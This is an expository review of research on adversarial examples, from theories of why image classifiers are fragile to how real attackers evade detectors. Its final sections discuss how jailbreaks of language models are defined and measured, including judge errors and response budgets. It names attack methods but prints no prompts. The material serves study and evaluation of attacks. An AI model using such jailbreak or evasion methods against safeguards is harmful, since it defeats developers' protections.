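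Tanay and Griffin objected in 2016 that linear models need not be this fragile. A shift of 100 changes the answer only if the natural score is less than about 100 from the boundary. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 values are always 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and the remaining 9,900 are always 0.5. One classifier gives each of the 100 informative values a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. Its scores are 0 and 100, the boundary is at 50, and the attack moves a score by only 1. Another classifier also gives the 9,900 constant values weights of +1 or −1. These add the same amount to every natural score, so with an adjusted boundary it is just as accurate, but now the attack moves the score by 100 and flips every answer. Linearity therefore explains how small changes can add up, but not why training produces fragile models.

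### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as any function f that computes a number from an input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker adds to each input x the change δ, within the budget, that makes y · f(x + δ) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this second condition is "non-robust".

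"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that real data contain useful non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but can be reversed by changing the input within the stated limits. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a model learns any pattern that predicts the label, including these. An attacker can then fool the model by reversing them.

A made-up example with two measurements shows why a model would rely on a fragile measurement. The first measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker may change each measurement by up to 0.2.

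| | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Average of y · f(x), no attack | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| The same average under attack | 0.57 | −0.89 |

If the measurements vary independently and follow normal distributions, the classifier that is most accurate on unaltered inputs gives the second measurement 40 times the weight of the first. It is right 98.7% of the time on unaltered inputs and 7.6% under attack. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 84.1% of the time on unaltered inputs and 78.8% under attack. For data of this general kind, Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on directions like the second measurement.

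### The relabelled-data experiment

If attacks work by changing real features, the perturbation should contain information about the target class, and a new model should be able to learn from it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original training images.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class.
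3. Alter the image slightly until the network classifies it as t.
4. Label the altered image t. To a person, the labels now look wrong.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
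| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible content of a picture was almost unrelated to its new label, so the new network must have learned mainly from the perturbations. With fixed targets, the new network scored only 43.7%, but this result is arguably more impressive. If the rule relabels every "cat" as "dog", a network that learns to call visible cats dogs will fail on ordinary test pictures.

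In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The fixed-target result is about ten points below the original, but both are far above chance.

In a reply to the original paper, Gabriel Goh found that attacks with random targets also shift robust features slightly towards the target, and that a model can gain a little test accuracy from this leak. The leak is unlikely to explain the fixed-target result, where the robust features point to the wrong class. In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new model learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and that fragile features need not be the only cause. They maintain that a model will stay vulnerable as long as nothing in its training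 discourages it from using fragile features.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They altered unrelated pictures until an adversarially trained network represented them internally much like the original training images. Ordinary training on these altered pictures produced a fairly robust model. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a model kept 42.2% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network, but only 2.0% at 8/255. The adversarially trained network used to make the data kept 61.6% at 8/255. Some researchers have taken this gap as evidence that robust features alone don't make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues instead argue that the altered pictures still contained fragile features, and that the model learned them again during ordinary training.

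### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran's attack pushes one network's prediction towards the target class while keeping the predictions of a group of similarly trained networks on the original label. When Crawford and colleagues trained new models on examples made this way, accuracy was about chance, at 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. They call such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

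To look for bugs among ordinary attacks, they trained four more networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They measured how much an attack on the original network changed the average output of the other four. A score of 1 means the average output changed by as much as it usually differs between real images of the two classes, and a score near 0 means it hardly changed. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

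| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

By this measure, bugs are common at very small budgets and almost absent at the usual 8/255. Sharpness-aware training searches for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs, but the average change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.013 per value, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. These results are decent evidence that the two weaknesses are separate.

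The exact shares are less convincing, because a very small change might partly alter a real feature, enough to make the attacked network err but too little to affect the others. Such a change would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues themselves suspect that the two kinds lie on a continuous scale.

### Geometry in many dimensions

Other explanations rely on concentration of measure rather than on how networks learn. Concentration of measure is the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any set that fills at least half the space. In a cube with sides from 0 to 1, the share of points farther than an L2 distance ε from such a set is at most e^(−πε²). For CIFAR-10, opposite corners of the cube are about 55 apart, but fewer than 0.01% of points are farther than 1.74 from the set. Changing every value in an image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 1.74.

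Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trace the use of such geometry to Gilmer and colleagues (2018), who studied points on concentric spheres. Shafahi and colleagues (2019) proved a more general theorem for the cube. It assumes that the classifier assigns a class less than half of the cube, and that real inputs of that class are spread out, with a density that never exceeds U. An input of that class is then either misclassified already or within L2 distance ε of an input with a different answer, with probability at least

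1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If inputs are spread evenly over the cube, U is 1 and the probability at ε = 1.74 is above 99.99%. The result holds for any classifier, but for a perfect one it means that the classes lie close together, not that the classifier makes errors.

The theorem would also apply to people, since they too divide pictures into classes. If photographs were spread this evenly, almost any cat picture could be altered by a change of L2 size 1.74 so that people would no longer call it a cat. Nobody has found that changes this small can usually do this, which was already a reason to doubt that photographs are spread so evenly.

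Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested it on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes. For each class, they estimated the volume of a box containing all its images and expressed that volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values in an image. For seed pictures of 96 × 96 pixels, λ averaged 2.91. The density U must then be at least e^(2.91n), so the theorem guarantees anything only if the mean squared change exceeds about 2.91/π, or 0.93. Turning a completely black picture white is a mean squared change of 1, whereas the attacks in the study typically needed 0.0001 or less.

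The estimate is crude because each class had barely more images than dimensions, and many of those images were altered copies of the same few hundred pictures. The box is therefore probably too small. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to apply, so it still seems safe to conclude that real classes break the assumption.

Pal and colleagues (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist if each class occupies a small enough region and the regions are far enough apart. Measurements support the first condition, but nobody knows how to test the second for real photographs.

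More input values seem to make attacks easier in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced the same pictures to several resolutions and trained 192 networks, each at one resolution. For the most robust network at each resolution, the table shows the change needed for 90% attack success, as a typical change per value and as a total L2 size. Both figures are converted from the mean squared change.

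| Pictures | Per value, 64 × 64 | Per value, 400 × 400 | L2 size, 64 × 64 | L2 size, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated scenes | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per value fell in every case, so the attack became harder to see. The total L2 size of the change rose, so the attack became easier only under a budget that averages over the values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the design of neural networks.

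### Why any label is within reach

Concentration explains why some wrong class is nearby, but a targeted attack must reach a specific one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the theorem by assuming that every class fills at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube. The extra L2 distance needed to reach a chosen class is then at most about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). When V₀ is 1/1000, this bound is about 1.5 in any number of dimensions, so the extra change per value shrinks as images get larger.

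The proof still assumes that inputs are spread out, which the paper's own measurements contradict, but the experiments partly agree with the proof. On food pictures, a targeted attack needed 3.6 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at the lowest resolution and 2.6 times at the highest. For AI-generated scenes, the ratio fell from 3.5 to 2.3 and then rose to 3.9 as resolution increased.

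Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, criticise concentration arguments on other grounds. Natural pictures of a class may all be near the centre of its region, far from any boundary, and only one other class may lie across the nearest boundary. Their alternative counts how many values an attacker has to change, the L0 or Hamming distance. It applies to networks built from piecewise linear units, which behave linearly within each small region of the input space:

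1. Take an input x and any input y from the target class.
2. Move from x towards y in tiny steps, and note how the network's m class scores change.
3. Reproduce each change in the scores by adjusting only about m chosen values of x. This is usually possible because it means solving m linear equations with about m unknowns.
4. Use the same values at every step.

The altered input has the same scores as another input y but differs from the original input x in only about m places, where m is the number of classes. On MNIST, which has ten digit classes, changing the same 11 pixels of an image was enough to switch a network from the original digit to any other, with high confidence.

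The argument puts no limit on how large or negative each chosen value can become, so the result may not be a valid image. It also works only for L0, because many tiny adjustments to the same 11 pixels still count as 11 changed pixels but can add up to a large L2 or L∞ change. The panda attack changes every value slightly, so it needs another explanation.

### Too little data

A robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied two normal distributions and concluded that robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification.

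Suppose every input has 10,000 values. In one class the values follow a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, in the other the signs are reversed, and every value also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The values of a single labelled example can serve as the weights of a linear classifier. The noise in the weights mostly cancels on new inputs, and the classifier is more than 99.9% accurate. But an attack that changes every value by 0.5 can make this classifier err, because it can choose the direction of each change so that the effects of the noise in the weights add up.

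| Source of the weights | Typical score of a new input | Fall in score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 10,000 | about 20,300 |
| Average of 25 examples | 10,000 | about 5,800 |
| True pattern | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The attack changes the classifier's answer if it pushes the score below zero. The ideal classifier is robust, but learning a robust classifier takes several more training examples, while one is enough for ordinary accuracy.

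Adversarially trained networks improve with more data, as they did with generated CIFAR-10 pictures. But more data without adversarial training seems to help little. In the tests by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, a classifier built on CLIP, whose training set was far larger than ImageNet, was easier to attack on the smallest food pictures than the three ordinary networks pre-trained on ImageNet. The models' designs also differed, so this is only suggestive. Bubeck and colleagues (2018) propose instead that the data may be sufficient but finding a robust classifier may take an infeasible amount of computation.

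### Networks with random weights

Fragility can also appear before a network has learned anything. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove this for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. They assume that

- the weights are independent random draws from normal distributions, as at the start of training
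- the number of layers is fixed, and layers don't get much wider from one to the next
- the activation function is smooth, which excludes the common ReLU, max(0, x), but allows smooth versions of it

For a given input and two possible answers, a single gradient step then flips the network's answer with probability at least 0.95. The step's length is roughly the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values, times a constant that depends on the network's design.

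The proof shows that the score is usually moderate in size, that the gradient is not too small, and that the gradient hardly changes over the distance of the step. A short step along the gradient therefore pushes the score past zero. This is close to the linear account, which did not explain why natural scores are small compared with what an aligned change can do. With random weights, they are small because the weights have no relation to the data.

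A random network has not learned to classify anything, so a change in its output isn't an error in any useful sense. The theorem does not cover trained weights, and training could in principle remove the weakness. But the theorem suggests that these networks start out fragile, and ordinary training may fail to correct this.

### Features that share directions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, explain adversarial examples by how trained networks represent concepts internally. They assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal values, and that it often represents more concepts than that space has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions can't then all be at right angles, so activating one concept partly activates or suppresses others. An attacker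 can use this interference to change the network's answer by altering inputs that have little to do with that answer.

Suppose an input lists the evidence for classes A, B, C and D, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A network has room for only two internal numbers, and stores A − C and B − D. With evidence of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and none for the others, it answers "A". If an attacker raises only the evidence for C, to 0.11, the first number falls to 0.39, below the second. The network then answers "B", which is wrong because A still has the most evidence.

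In small networks trained on a task like this, PGD found perturbations very close to those the theory predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They then compared the predicted and actual effects that attacks had on classes other than the source and target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The network with the two-dimensional layer was only 58.7% accurate, and attacks on ordinary networks succeed even when the output layer has plenty of dimensions. Interference in that layer is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in ordinary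 networks, though earlier layers might matter more. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

### Compatible explanations and the test of transfer

Several of these accounts explain different things. Linearity is about how small changes add up, fragile features are about which patterns a model learns, and superposition is about how it stores them. All three can be true of one network, although they conflict on details. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network represents it.

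The fragile-feature and limited-data accounts differ on whether unlimited data would make classifiers robust. More data wouldn't help in the example with two measurements, because the most accurate classifier is fragile. In the example with 10,000 noisy values, the ideal classifier is robust, and more data solves the problem. The relabelled-data experiment supports the fragile-feature account for at least part of the effect, because a new network could not have learned to classify test images from noise peculiar to the training images.

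Transfer separates the accounts further:

| Explanation | Does it predict transfer? |
|---|---|
| Linearity | yes, if models learn similar weights |
| Fragile features | yes, if models learn the same features |
| Bugs of one set of weights | no |
| Concentration of measure, or few changed values | no |
| Limited data | not between models trained on separate data |
| Random weights | no |
| Shared directions | yes, if the data lead models to similar arrangements |

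An adversarial change can transfer between linear models that are only slightly similar. Suppose two models each have 10,000 weights of size 1, and the signs of only 55% of them match. Their gradients are then 84 degrees apart, but the change that moves the first model's score by 100 still moves the second's by 10, ten times the effect of random noise of the same size. This may be why untargeted attacks transferred well between networks whose gradients were almost at right angles.

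Concentration arguments show that each model has an error near x, but not that two models share one. The limited-data account explains transfer even less well, because it predicts little transfer between models trained on different data. In the example with noisy values, an attack on a classifier built from one training example lowers that classifier's score by about 20,300, but lowers the score of one built from a different example by only about 800. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer even between networks trained on entirely different images, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation.

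Ilyas and colleagues tested their prediction by training five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 transferred more often to the designs that learned more from those images. Five designs is a small sample, but new models also failed to learn from adversarial examples that don't transfer, which supports the same conclusion.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the cause more directly by varying the correlations in the input data, though only in small artificial networks. When the input values varied independently, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When correlations forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred.

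## Whether real attackers face these limits

Because adversarial examples transfer between models, an attacker may fool a deployed model without access to its internals. Many papers on defences therefore present small perturbations as a security threat. They assume that real attackers start from an input they did not choose, have to keep the change small, and can search well enough to find a change that works. An attacker who can submit anything has no reason to stay within 8/255 of a particular picture, and a defence that works within that limit may not slow them down at all.

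### What attackers are free to submit

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit to the model and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

| The attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|
| a given input, altered so slightly that nobody can tell | none found |
| a given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
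| any input that looks genuine to people | getting past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| any input that delivers a certain content or function | spam, malware |
| anything | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone who pirates a live match has to start from a given input, because the viewers want to see that match. But the viewers also want the stream to succeed, and will put up with cropping or with footage filmed from a television screen. Spammers and malware writers have more freedom, since they write the input themselves and can start again if a version fails. A less noticeable change would often help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't find one still has other options.

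Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches, and "none found" means only that five people could not think of a convincing case in 2018. Still, by then more than fifty defence papers had adopted rules close to those in the first row, with a randomly drawn starting input and a fixed Lp limit. The scenarios those papers gave as motivation fit the rules badly. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A better fit is a driver who wants traffic cameras to misread a number plate that still looks normal to the police. But a misread plate only leads to a human review of the photograph, and there are cheaper ways to obscure a plate.

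The rule that someone else picks the starting input matters as much as the size limit. Without it, an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Researchers exclude these errors when they measure a perturbation's effect, but a real attacker has no reason to ignore them. The leading defended CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered pictures, so the test set attack takes about 16 tries on average. It takes about 20 against an ordinary network with 95% accuracy, so by this measure the defended model is slightly easier to attack.

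Goodfellow, who was on the team, disagreed with the others about how much ordinary errors matter. In his view, security depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, and a single gradient step finds one on most pictures for most undefended models. He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers who keep to the limit, a model's overall accuracy is

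(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

The leading model outperforms the ordinary network, whose robust accuracy is zero, once p exceeds about 1.8%. For one defended model in 2018, the threshold was 7.1%. Choosing a model by this comparison is sensible only if attackers keep to the limit.

### How attackers evaded deployed systems

Gilmer and colleagues cite several documented evasions, but none is a perturbation with a fixed budget like the panda example. Spammers misspell words that filters associate with spam, and create new images to carry their advertisements. Malware authors encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it, so two copies may have little in common. Hackers have reported breaking the iPhone X's face recognition. Misspelling comes closest to a fixed-budget perturbation, because it makes small edits to a message the spammer wants to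 keep, but a spammer can go on misspelling words as long as readers still understand the message.

The most detailed evidence comes from phishing, where a fake web page imitates a known brand to steal passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared researchers' assumptions with what attackers do. A security company gave them data from a deep-learning phishing detector it had in use. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades. They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

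A phishing page has to fool people as well as the detector. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed participants pages drawn from 100 real phishing pages that had passed a commercial detector through tricks such as blurry logos and background patterns. Participants spotted these more easily than ordinary phishing pages. On evasive pages that the researchers made themselves, people noticed added typos but tended to overlook a new background image, which changes far more of the page. As with photographs, the size of a change was a poor guide to whether people would notice it.

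For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues obtained hundreds of evasive phishing pages from a security company. They thought most were "poorly crafted", but some fooled nearly all of the 126 participants, who did not know the study was about phishing.

These samples probably leave out the most successful attacks. Draganovic and colleagues report that the company's detector scores how closely a page resembles a known brand's site without being identical to it. The detector treats a high score as phishing and a low score as harmless, and sends anything in between to staff for inspection. The pages they studied came from the middle group. An attack that pushed the score low enough would never reach the staff, and the company might never learn of it. The 9,000 pages have the same gap, because the detector was uncertain about them too. Apruzzese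 and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients and conclude, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Whether attackers can search well enough

An outsider rarely has the model's parameters and may not get useful replies to queries. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The final decision draws on several layers and takes time, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped, whereas *Square Attack* and similar methods need prompt replies from one fixed model.

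Network intrusion detectors are even harder to probe. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that their designers never meant outsiders to query them, and that their features are too closely linked for an attacker to change each one freely. It also repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

Attackers can succeed without gradients. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The contest ranked teams by how few queries they used, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. An attacker short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. Research papers rarely account for attackers' time and effort.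 Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly defends gradient-based tests by arguing that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search, trying random changes and keeping the best. A gradient attack can then stand in for a slower attack that a real adversary could carry out. This argument is reasonable where the attacker gets enough feedback to rank the changes, but it doesn't apply to a system like Facebook's. Attackers may also come to need less skill, since language-model agents could already break some published defences in 2025.

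### Why study small changes anyway

A model must withstand small changes to withstand an attacker with fewer limits, but withstanding small changes isn't enough. An attacker who can make larger changes can still make all the small ones, so the model's robust accuracy against that attacker can't be higher than its robust accuracy against small changes. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, this means accuracy of at most 73.71% against anyone who knows the model and can alter pixels at will.

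A network that resists changes within a stated limit can still fail when an attacker ignores that limit. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues still classified 88% of digits correctly under the best contest attack at its limit of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues brought its accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels, by any amount, while the digits stayed recognisable. Drawing a line at random across the image also caused errors, with a median of six queries needed to find one.

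Robustness to small changes is necessary only if the attacker can make those changes. A malware author, for example, often can't set a program's features to arbitrary values.

Another reply is that a small limit makes success measurable, because nobody has to relabel the altered input. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the Lp limit as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. So far that mostly hasn't happened. The best defences train the model directly against changes within the chosen limit, and they seem not to help much against other kinds of change.

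The problem can also be worth studying even if nobody attacks classifiers, because the failures that Szegedy and colleagues found would still need explaining. These replies justify the research, but they don't show that a model with higher robust accuracy is safer to deploy.

### Prompts without a starting input

Language models strain the definition further. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the ICML conference, discuss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. (Altered images sent to multimodal models can still have an ordinary pixel limit.)

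Whether an image classifier's answer is wrong depends on the input, so an attack needs a limit that preserves the true label. A developer may instead prohibit a language model from giving certain dangerous instructions. Giving them is a failure whatever the prompt, so there is no original label to preserve and no natural starting input from which to measure a distance.

In the definition by parts, the fixed model f and the intended error remain, but x has no role and the allowed set S(x) becomes every possible text. Some prompts that produce the error still reveal no meaningful weakness. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. Deciding which prompts should count still requires a rule, but distance doesn't provide one.

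Researchers could impose an artificial limit, such as a fixed number of added words. Rando and colleagues note that researchers have largely avoided this option in favour of attackers without limits. That choice is more realistic, but it gives up the main advantage of the Lp problem. Automated search is also much weaker on text, and people still find worse failures than programs do, so a failed automated attack is poor evidence that a language model is robust.

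Some researchers think the task is easier than image robustness, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not be right about every input. Rando and colleagues reply that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define or test what the model must never say. They see two good reasons to research attacks. One is to expose real weaknesses, for which a loose definition of harm may be enough. The other is to gain scientific understanding, for which they recommend narrow problems with exact definitions. They point out that even the Lp problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

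### Judges that make mistakes

A program can check an image attack by comparing two labels. To decide whether a written answer is harmful, investigators usually ask another language model to act as a judge. (Some attacks on language models don't need one. If the aim is to make an agent send an unauthorised email, a test can check whether it sent the email.)

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels on responses produced by five attack methods against four openly available models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance overall. Agreement between judges didn't reliably show that a verdict was right, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong one.

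The comparison with a coin flip covers only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy on all responses would probably be much higher. The study also can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

But investigators count the flagged responses as successes. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses among them, yet it gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, the reverse of what those counts imply. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper also reports that responses became rarer as the harm rating rose. If so, only about 22% of the flagged responses were harmful by the human standard, which measured whether the model complied with the request, not whether its instructions would work.

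Mistakes like these make attacks that produce many responses look more successful than they are. Suppose a model never says anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently of one another. An attack that collects 100 responses to each request and needs only one to be flagged will appear to succeed on 63% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a comparison in which the attack with the highest reported success rate, which samples a great many responses, had the lowest rate after correction for the judge's mistakes.

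The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. It is only approximate because one request may have several flagged responses. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five independent flagged responses is harmful. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses instead of stopping at the first.

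### Rankings that depend on the response budget

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful on a request if at least one of up to K responses passed the judge, so K acts as a budget. If each response has an independent chance p of success, the chance for the request is

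1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If an attack has an independent 1% chance of succeeding on each response, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% for one response to about 60% for 90, although the attack is no better on any single try.

The ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna reversed when the team changed the budgets:

| Setting | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original: one response for DeepInception, up to 25 for rewriting | 32% | 64% |
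| Revised: up to five responses for each | 66% | 16% |

The response budget may not explain the whole reversal, because the revised setting also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one. A random choice of 50 requests would rarely produce gaps this large by chance, but Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment or claim statistical significance. If DeepInception had a 32% chance of success on every request, five independent tries would raise its success rate to 85%. Its actual gain was smaller, so some requests were probably much harder than others.

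The choice of judge mattered even more. One family of attacks succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when a program counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) when a language model judged whether the response gave specific and convincing help. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses selected for review merely restated the request, without refusing it or giving any help.

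Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2, a model from 2023. With one response per request, all three evaluation methods gave a success rate of zero. With 100 responses per request, the refusal-phrase test gave 100%, a trained classifier 80% and the language-model judge 50%. An informal review by hand found about 42%. An attack that uses 100 responses should therefore be compared with 100 responses to the unaltered request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of responses, much as image researchers plot it against ε.
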